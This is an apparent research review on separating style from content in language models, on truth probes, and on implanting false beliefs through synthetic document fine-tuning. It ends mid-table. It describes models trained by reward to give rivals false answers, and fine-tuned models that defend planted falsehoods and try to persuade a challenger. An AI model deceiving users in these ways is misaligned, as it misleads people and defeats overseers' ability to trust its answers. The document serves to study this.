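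*Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Yan, Kong et al., 2024) proves that style and content can be separated without paired examples or style labels, under certain assumptions. One is that style influences less of the text than content does, as when tense shows only in the verbs. To show that style can be recovered as well as content, the paper also assumes that the parts of the text influenced by a content variable and a style variable do not fully overlap. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves a similar result for a method that matches the distribution of content across non-parallel collections, provided the learned representation is suitably sparse. The method doesn't require the number of content and style variables in advance.

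Paired examples offer a more direct solution. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, train one encoder to give the same output for texts with the same content, and another to give the same output for texts with the same style. A decoder must reconstruct the text's embedding from both outputs. If the two matching errors and the reconstruction error all fall to zero, the separation is unique except for how each encoder labels its outputs. The proof assumes that content and style vary independently. Darwin's letters violate this assumption because their Victorian prose never covers modern topics such as satellites.

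### Content that leaks into "style"

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured what happens when style and content vary together. They trained classifiers to recognise English Bible translations and controlled how many passages the translations had in common. Their overlap measure is

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the passage. At α = 0 the translations have no passages in common, so the subject alone gives away the translation. At α = 1 they all contain the same passages, and the subject reveals nothing.

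With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on test data of the same kind but only 55.3% accurate, near chance, on fully shared passages. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 86% to 89% at every level of overlap. Liu and colleagues also tried to match each passage to its counterpart in another translation using only the classifiers' internal representations. They succeeded more than 70% of the time with classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time with those trained at α = 1. An adapter trained only on Darwin's letters has much the same problem as the α = 0 classifier, because nothing in its data separates Darwin's voice from his subjects.

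Even representations designed to capture style can contain content. Wibisono and Wang tested two published style embeddings on simple reviews of food and drink. A classifier could tell from the embeddings whether a review was about food or drink with 96% and 97% accuracy. With their own paired method, accuracy fell to 52%, about chance.

The same method failed on real news headlines. A language model had produced pairs with the same style by changing each headline's subject to university life while keeping its "grammatical skeleton". The resulting "style" was mostly that skeleton, and transferring it could destroy a headline's meaning. A headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians" when given the style of a headline about flights to Vietnam. The pairs were based on too narrow a definition of style, so even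 a method that fit them perfectly would have separated style from content incorrectly.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs to style. Many count sentiment as style, but Wibisono and Wang point out that turning a positive review into a negative one can change what it asserts. Sentiment and expressed certainty have to count as content when the question is what a model believes.

### Removing content directions while an adapter trains

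Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, address the problem inside the model. They describe the probability that author a writes text t as

Tₐ(t) = ∫ Sₐ(t | c) dCₐ(c)

where Cₐ is the distribution of content the author chooses and Sₐ is how the author expresses a given content. Only Tₐ is observable. Their method, EDITORS, tries to direct an adapter towards Sₐ in four steps:

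1. GPT-4o mini rewrites each training passage as short, neutral statements. A scene from a novel yields "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him."
2. The researchers train a content adapter on these statements.
3. They apply singular value decomposition to the content adapter's weights. This ranks input directions by how strongly the adapter responds to them. The top k directions form the columns of a matrix V.
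4. They train a new style adapter on the original passages, but remove the content directions from each input activation x before the layer uses it: x′ = (I − VVᵀ)x.

If an activation is (3, 4) and the only content direction is (1, 0), the projection leaves x′ = (0, 4). The layer then computes (W + ΔW)x′, so neither the original weights W nor the style adapter ΔW receives the removed part. The researchers discard the content adapter but keep the projection when they use the model.

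EDITORS therefore prevents the adapter from using certain content directions as it learns. Wang and colleagues also tried training an ordinary adapter and applying the projection to its weights afterwards, but this version was worse than EDITORS at identifying authors on all three benchmarks. They suggest that an ordinary adapter mixes style with content, so removing the content directions also removes cues to the author. A developer with a finished Darwin adapter probably can't subtract its content and treat what remains as style.

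For authorship attribution, the researchers first trained the style adapter briefly on the original passages without projection. The table gives the percentage of authors that Llama-3.1-8B identified correctly with and without this warm-up.

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | EDITORS, no warm-up | EDITORS with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 50 authors | 67.3 | 66.8 | 80.4 |
| Blogs, 50 authors | 65.3 | 62.1 | 83.8 |
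| Literature, 30 authors | 75.7 | 73.3 | 82.3 |

The full method is much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but without the warm-up it is slightly worse. Since the warm-up lets the adapter learn content, these gains don't show that EDITORS identifies authors by style alone.

The imitation experiments give better evidence of separation. The model had to write about the same seven subjects, such as a group surviving after getting stranded, in the voice of each of 30 literary authors. Six classifiers attributed EDITORS' passages to the intended author 55.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the authors' books. Two language models scored content preservation at 68.2% for EDITORS and 59.6% for fine-tuning. EDITORS also copied less of the author's training text, with a BLEU overlap of 27.4 against 47.2. These experiments used no warm-up. Adding it hardly changed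 style similarity, but content preservation fell to 39.2% and overlap rose to 45.6.

Removing 16 directions (k = 16) instead of 4 raised content preservation from 54.7% to 69.5% and reduced overlap with the training text from 29.4 to 25.1, while style similarity changed little. Attribution was also most accurate at k = 16, which removes every direction in the content adapter.

Two further tests show that the separation is incomplete. On questions about facts in the training passages, models with the style adapter scored only slightly lower than models with an adapter trained without projection. A classifier given the neutral statements identified the right one of 30 literary authors 27.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. That could be because authors write about different things, or because the neutral statements keep some of their style. If they do keep some style, the "content"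 directions include it, and EDITORS removes some of the style it is meant to teach.

EDITORS therefore makes a model copy less and follow a requested subject better, but it hasn't been shown to remove a false belief. To use it for that purpose, researchers would have to compare the trained and original models under the same projection, since the projection alone changes how the original model processes text.

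### Steering style without losing truth

Researchers can also impose a style without fine-tuning through activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it writes. The vector might be the average difference between the activations for Shakespearean and ordinary answers. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that steering answers toward a Shakespearean style can also make them less truthful. The model still has its knowledge, as it does when instructed to sound warm.

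They traced the problem to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads responded both to style and to whether an answer was true. In those heads, the style and truth directions overlapped more than elsewhere, so pushing activations towards a Shakespearean style also moved them along the truth direction.

Their method, StyliTruth, starts from pairs of answers that differ only in style and pairs that differ only in truth. For each head, the researchers train one simple classifier to recognise style and another to recognise truth, then select the heads where each works best. Singular value decomposition of the activation differences between paired answers gives the main directions for style and for truth. In heads selected for both, they first remove the style directions from the truth differences:

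ΔÃ = ΔA(I − VₛVₛᵀ)

Here each row of ΔA is the difference between a true and a false answer, and the columns of Vₛ are the style directions. StyliTruth then extracts new truth directions, at right angles to the style directions, from ΔÃ. As the model writes, StyliTruth pushes it towards both the style and the truth, and pushes harder at tokens whose activations are further from the target.

The researchers tested it on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat in the styles of Shakespeare and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of answers that a classifier recognised as having the target style, and the second is the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

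| Steering method | *Red Chamber* | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 7.5 / 59.7 | 38.8 / 23.6 |
| ITI | 97.5 / 9.7 | 98.8 / 19.4 |
| DRESS | 98.8 / 30.6 | 97.5 / 33.3 |
| StyliTruth | 91.3 / 50.0 | 97.5 / 38.9 |

StyliTruth's truth score in the *Red Chamber* style fell from 50.0% to 31.9% without the step that separates the directions. This drop is the best evidence that the separation helps, because StyliTruth also steers directly towards truth, which could raise the score even without the separation.

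The results don't show how much steering reduces truthfulness, because the comparison has no unsteered model. LM Steer is closest to an unsteered model in the *Red Chamber* test, where it barely changed the style. In the Shakespeare test, however, it produced a weaker style than DRESS and was still less truthful, so the loss of truthfulness depends on how a method edits the activations as well as on how strong the style is. The test also seems to have used only 72 questions, since every truth score in the table is a multiple of 1/72. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in the Shakespeare style is only four answers.

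Shen and colleagues argue that removing the style directions loses little information about truth. They estimate the loss as K/d, where K is the number of style directions and d is the number of dimensions in a head's activations. This assumes that the style directions overlap with the truth differences no more than random directions would. But the method removes style directions only in heads that respond to both style and truth, where the researchers found more overlap than elsewhere, so the real loss could be larger.

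### When one word carries both

Style and content are hardest to separate when the same word marks a period style and is part of a claim. In "light travels through the aether", the word "aether" sounds Victorian, but it is also part of the claim about what light travels through. "Miasma" and "phlogiston" raise the same difficulty. Such cases are close to the full overlap between style and content that Yan and colleagues have to rule out.

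EDITORS could mishandle "aether" whether its rewriter keeps the word or replaces it. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to keep names and entities unchanged, so the neutral statements would probably still contain "aether". The content adapter would then learn the word, and the projection could remove a real feature of the Victorian voice along with the claim. If the rewriter replaced "aether" with "space", the neutral statements would no longer contain the claim, and the style adapter could learn it as part of the author's style.

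A better test uses sentences that separate the word from the claim. "Light waves need a material medium, even between the stars" makes the claim without the word "aether", while "No aether fills the space between the stars" uses the word to deny the claim. If training makes sentences containing "aether" more probable whether they affirm or deny that it exists, the model may have learned only vocabulary. If training makes the sentence about a material medium more probable relative to its denial, it has changed how the model treats the claim itself. As with any test of belief, the prompt must also avoid evoking the Darwin persona.

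## What a truth probe reads when a model says what is false

A model can write a false sentence without believing it, so researchers also apply truth probes to its activations. They use these probes to test how deeply a model believes an implanted false fact, or whether a model that speaks as Darwin also represents the aether as real. The results can only be interpreted in light of what the probe has learned to detect.

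### Building a truth probe

To build a truth probe, researchers collect simple statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They run each one through the model and record h, the list of activations at one layer for the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, and a fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The vector w is the truth direction. Activations further along it look more like those of true statements.

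Researchers then test the probe on statements they did not use to fit it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed one gives 0.

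Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found such directions without any labels. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No", and searched for a w and b that gave the two versions consistent and confident probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. For each question, the search minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. The method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. This suggested that a probe could recover knowledge stored in a model even when the model's answers are wrong.

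Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed a truth direction from labelled statements more simply, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They also tried to rule out the possibility that the probe was detecting word association or the probability of the text. "Paris" and "France" go together in true statements about where Paris is, and adding negated statements to the training data breaks this link. Negated statements can also be false but probable. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is the country the model gives the highest probability after "not in". Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of this kind. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, by contrast, truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish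 vocabulary.

A truth direction could arise because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements in training text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a small artificial model that separating true from false helps to predict later words when training text has this pattern. If large models learn the direction in the same way, it may partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text seems.

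A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading something the model represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the model it was probing.

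Researchers can adapt the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a control probe can learn only from position. If most of the false statements in a truth dataset were in a Victorian style and most of the true ones in a modern style, training a probe on labels shuffled within each style would show how accurate a probe could be using style alone.

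### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

A probe can pass such controls and still measure the wrong property, if that property agrees with truth on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

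Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, through a LoRA adapter, until it answered falsely on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

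The AUROC of 0.006 is a reason to doubt that conclusion. If the bit had disappeared from the activations, the probe would have been guessing, and its AUROC would have been near 0.5. Instead, it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.994.

The labels explain how this can happen:

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
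| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on ally trials use the same activations and labels, so they have the same w and b. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials wouldn't separate the two probes, because the labels agree on all of them.

In the rival rows the two columns are opposites, so any pair of trials with different bits that the probe ranks correctly under one label is ranked wrongly under the other, and a tie counts as half under both. The probe's two AUROCs therefore add up to one. For example, suppose it gives two rival trials with bit 1 the scores 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 the scores 0.3 and 0.9. As a truth probe, it should score the bit-1 trials higher, but it does so in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so its AUROC is 0.25.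 As a prescribed-answer probe, it should score the bit-0 trials higher, which it does in the other three pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

The labels alone don't determine whether the probe will track the true bit or the prescribed answer on rival trials. The relative size of their components in the activation may matter too. Suppose, as an invented example, that h has one component for each, and that the prescribed-answer component is three times as large because the model is about to give that answer. With 1 coded as +1 and 0 as −1, the ally activations are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and a standard fit to them gives weights proportional to (1, 3). On a rival trial with bit 1, the prescribed answer is 0, so the activation is (1, −3) and the score is 1 − 9 = −8, which has the wrong sign. If the truth component were larger, the same procedure would give the right sign. Weights of (1, 0) give the right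 sign on both ally and both rival activations, and including rival trials in the training data pushes the fit towards those weights.

Jayabahu's results across layers and models are consistent with this account. The ally-only probes that failed at the final layer worked perfectly at some earlier layers, which are further from the answer. The table gives final-layer AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials.

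| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Mistral had learned to give rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so its answers to them were unrelated to the truth. Its ally-only probe didn't reverse.

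The probe fitted on both kinds of trial used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. Still, the probe's perfect score shows that the activations contain more than the speaker and the prescribed answer, because no linear combination of those two gives the true bit in all four rows.

A probe trained on ordinary facts has a similar weakness when researchers apply it to a fine-tuned model. In its training data, the true statements are also the ones an honest assistant would affirm. If the Darwin model's activations for the aether claim score as true, the model may take the claim to be true or may only be ready to affirm it in character. The risk of confusing the two is probably smaller when researchers read the activations at the end of a bare statement than just before an answer, as Jayabahu did. Researchers could reduce it further by including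 roles in which the model affirms known falsehoods and denies known truths.

### Frozen and refitted probes

After fine-tuning, researchers can score the changed model's activations with a probe fitted on the original model (a frozen probe) or fit a new one (a refitted probe). Jayabahu compared the two methods across 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals, using the same Llama-3.1-8B weights throughout. Probes refitted for each wording on ally trials alone had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe fitted on one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so testing on honest answers couldn't show which probe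 would fail.

Frozen probes can also fail when applied to a different kind of prompt. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that stated the bit, then applied it to prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. In one model, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

A refitted probe shows whether truth is still recoverable from the changed model, while a frozen one shows whether a claim now looks true by the original model's standard. The frozen probe comes closer to testing whether fine-tuning changed a belief, but it must first be shown to work on ordinary facts in the changed model. *Social Priors* (2026) includes this check for a probe fitted on the original Qwen3-32B, which had AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 fine-tuned versions. However, with the threshold set so that only 1% of false statements passed as true, the probe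 classified only half of the true ones correctly in the median model. Such a probe is better for comparing groups of statements than for judging a single claim.

Sturgeon and colleagues similarly checked whether their probe still worked after a change of format. The probe, fitted on plain text, had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on ordinary statements presented as chat. Calibrated lift, their measure for historical figures, also places a claim's score on a scale set by known truths and falsehoods.

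### Recoverable truth and truth the model uses

In Jayabahu's main experiments the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for inferring the bit, such as one that sets it to 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was already readable by layer 4. Probes can therefore recover a bit that the model has inferred. But no model in these tests reliably deceived rivals about an inferred bit, so it is unknown whether the main result holds for inferred bits.

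It is also unclear whether the models use the bit that the probe recovers. When Jayabahu added the direction from the probe fitted on both kinds of trial to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma, when the true bit was 1, between 37% and 52% of answers were truthful, depending on how strongly the direction was added. The ally-only direction was much worse at detecting the truth, but adding it moved the rate between 16% and 93%. Even that doesn't show that the model uses the truth, because adding the same direction on every trial could simply favour the answer "1". These results therefore don't establish that the bit affects the models' reasoning, as a belief in the working sense must.

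### Instructed answers and the model's own judgement

Instructions can change a model's activations considerably without fine-tuning. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The deceptive instruction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. The researchers compared activations using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The features were nearly the same under the honest and neutral instructions but shifted sharply under the deceptive one, mostly between layers 10 and 16 of 32. A large shift in the Darwin model's activations could likewise come from playing a role.

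Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the instructed answer, and these worked under all three instructions. They take this as a sign that the model keeps its factual information. But under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, as in the rival rows of Jayabahu's table. The accuracy of a probe fitted on that condition alone therefore can't show whether it detects the truth or the instructed answer.

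Truth also tends to coincide with the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by asking models whether they believed answers they had just given. A model may answer that 14 × 14 is 196 and then reject that answer, or answer 197 and endorse it. Directions fitted to tell correct from incorrect answers mostly ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected. This held in all eight tests, across four models, in which Lu fitted a direction on mathematics and applied it to film questions, or the reverse.

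This is a serious fault for detecting errors but partly good news for studying belief, since beliefs can be false. However, Lu measures the model's judgement by a yes-or-no answer, which could also depend on the persona the model has adopted.

### Unfamiliar wording

Style can affect a probe even when the claim stays the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation and Yoda-like word order. They used perplexity to estimate how much each altered set differed from pre-training text. On the original statements in the simplest dataset, probes for Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the statements became less like pre-training text. This held across four datasets and four model families, though scores for Gemma-3 4B barely declined.

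The researchers trained new probes on each altered set, so the drop means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations themselves, not just that old probes failed to transfer. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model normally answered correctly. Translation into French and Spanish reduced probe performance more than its perplexity would predict, while negation had almost no effect on the non-linear probe. Some alterations may also have damaged the content, since heavy typos can obscure a name the claim depends on.

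Victorian prose is another kind of unfamiliar wording. Before interpreting a probe's score for a claim about the aether in Darwin's style, researchers should write ordinary facts and falsehoods in the same style and check that the probe still separates them, for example "whales breathe air" from "whales breathe water". They should repeat the check after fine-tuning, because training on Darwin's letters makes the style more familiar to the model. That could help the probe separate true from false Victorian sentences even if the model's beliefs haven't changed.

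### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation, as decoded by the probe, is mostly right where the model should know the answer. Truth probes do well on simple facts, but on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a published type of probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements. Accuracy can't settle the aether case directly, because a belief in the aether would be false, so it can only show that the probe works on other claims.

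A coherent probe gives opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation, and the same verdict on rephrasings of a claim. Evidence that probes do this is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that simple probes generalise well across logical transformations when the model represents truth distinctly, but Haller and colleagues' results show that wording can matter a great deal. Coherence alone is also not enough to identify belief, because many other properties satisfy it, and "true according to Darwin" could be as coherent as "true".

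Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others. But these probes almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) to detect when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt asked it to speak as a dishonest person. A probe trained on all these cases together worked on each of them. Truth probes therefore only partly meet the uniformity requirement, and the social pressure and role-play that made the single-kind probes fail are common in tests of fine-tuned models.

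Use is the hardest standard to test. It requires that the representation guide the model's output as a belief guides what a person says. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along their truth direction while the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. The shift towards "true" closed 85% of the gap between its responses to false and true statements, and the opposite shift closed 97%. A direction found by logistic regression closed only 33% and 52%, although it classified the translations about equally well. A direction trained on likely and unlikely text closed 70% and 54%, so a large effect on answers doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

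Ying and colleagues found that steering along a general truth direction made answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one subject improved them. Together with Jayabahu's steering results, this means that truth probes have the weakest support on the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as an honest one, so researchers can't say how a belief should affect answers without knowing what the model is trying to do.

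They also hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes a model's weights. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning therefore requires separate evidence that the truth direction plays the same role in both versions. Researchers could get such evidence by running the same steering test on both.

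## Implanting false beliefs by fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to change what a model treats as true, whereas any such change in the experiments on tone was a side effect. Researchers choose a false claim, have a language model generate thousands of documents written as if it were true, and train another model on them. Safety researchers hope to use the method to control what AI systems believe. It also provides examples of what a changed belief looks like, which help in judging whether other fine-tuning has changed a belief unintentionally.

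In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts and measured belief depth, meaning how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. They tested whether models used the claim in reasoning, kept to it when challenged, and represented it as true in their activations.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The developer starts with a "universe context", a few paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for it and its consequences. This detail answers questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if the false claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the context should specify whether a year would still be the same length.

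A language model then proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them once. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per fact this way, about 20 million tokens, for roughly $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, using the same kind of loss as in pre-training.

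Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag that didn't count towards the loss, so the adapter could learn to mention cake temperatures only after the tag. Models trained without the tag and the web pages often mentioned the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. A reader could mistake these excessive mentions for a strong belief.

Zhao and colleagues, whose models could state new facts but reasoned poorly with them, used about 10,000 characters per fact, several thousand times less text than the SDF experiments. In the SDF experiments, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety also mattered. When the 40,000 training documents were generated from fewer distinct prompts, models answered direct questions about the fact just as well but were much worse at applying it elsewhere. Training on paraphrases can therefore teach a model to repeat a claim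 without teaching it much about what the claim implies.

### The facts and the rival methods

The 24 facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge contradicts it |
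| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Some training data about the event contradicts it |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his "Liberation Day" tariffs within days | Nothing contradicts it |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes one layer's weights so that a subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") leads to a new object ("450°F"). It limits the change to directions that should not affect other facts. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so the researchers had to break each universe context into many short claims.

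### Does the model use the claim?

To see whether a model used the cake claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last question doesn't mention baking temperature, but hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the claim should affect the estimate. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response by whether it fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out unclear responses.

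Models trained with SDF or given a persuasive prompt used the implanted facts in most such tasks, though they used egregious facts less in the practical tasks. Edited models mostly did not use the implanted facts. Because prompting also worked, a model can pass these tests by going along with the claims in its prompt. The tests are therefore better at detecting when a model merely repeats a claim than at distinguishing belief from compliance.

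The judge could also count a claim as used when it had little effect on the result. One of the subtle invented facts is that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes in psychology and finance, the prompted model cited this effect and estimated $23 million, while the edited model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The SDF model also cited it and estimated $66 million, but these are single answers, and most of the difference came from the SDF model's assumption about class sizes.

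### Does the claim survive a challenge?

The researchers challenged both the prompted and the SDF models by telling each one that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models' answers barely changed, while the prompted models went back to the truth much more often.

In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the implanted fact for four turns. SDF models mostly kept defending the fact, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Kansans had rejected the amendment, with 59% against, but in the published debate about it the SDF model kept explaining how it had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model defended the same false result at first, then conceded that its account was "indeed problematic". Belief in egregiously false facts, such as the cake temperature, was less robust. A model trained to believe in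 inverse-cube gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two methods. The researchers put each fact in the prompt during training and trained the model on 200 to 500 documents that assume the fact is true. After this training, facts in the prompt influenced the model more than they influence an ordinary model. But the model gave up these beliefs when someone challenged them over several turns, and beliefs from ordinary SDF held up better under the same pressure.

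Longer reasoning didn't reliably correct SDF models' false beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering. They asked it to reason critically in up to 30 steps, to imagine working on the question for a full day, or to use a fixed number of tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the beliefs. In one example, the model still recommended 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, even though its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

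The longest useful reasoning ran to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training had never rewarded the model for questioning its own beliefs. A model with more practice questioning its beliefs might catch the error.

External evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, SDF models often gave up the false fact. But a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as far toward the false fact. Language models are generally swayed by documents in this way, so the result doesn't show that the SDF models' beliefs were unusually shallow.

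### Belief and pretence

A model could pass many of these tests by acting as if the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues therefore told an unmodified model to pretend that the false universe context was real. It gave the expected answers to direct questions, but did so much less often when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. When a false answer could cause real harm, it also gave up the false claim more readily than SDF models did, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff.

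They also tested whether a model can learn a false claim as a pretence. When every document carried a warning that its content was false, belief weakened only for egregious facts. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it, but still learned the claims. They then trained on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt for the tests, the model no longer accepted any of the claims.

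In the formula for voice, character and belief, the instruction to pretend lets training make false answers more probable for a speaker who is pretending, without changing the usual assistant's answers. Slocum and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which training updates a role-playing part of the model. They haven't located such a part, but the result shows that training on the same claim can change a belief or teach a role, depending on how the examples present it. The format also matters, because the same instruction placed above documents weakened the implanted beliefs but didn't fully prevent them.

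### Probes that expect implanted facts

To look for belief in the activations, the researchers fitted a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to simple multiple-choice questions, then applied it to questions about the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. SDF facts usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. Facts from a system prompt usually passed too, although models abandon them under pressure.

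The probe may therefore have been detecting which answer the context called for, rather than which answer the model treated as true. It read the activations at the answer letter, where Jayabahu's experiment showed that the two are easy to confuse. When the researchers used whole conversational answers instead, SDF facts passed less clearly, and the original model's false answers often passed too, so the probe was unreliable in that format.

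A stricter test uses adversarial probes, which learn from implanted facts as well as ordinary ones. The table shows why this helps.

| Statement | True? | Supported by the training documents? |
|---|---|---|
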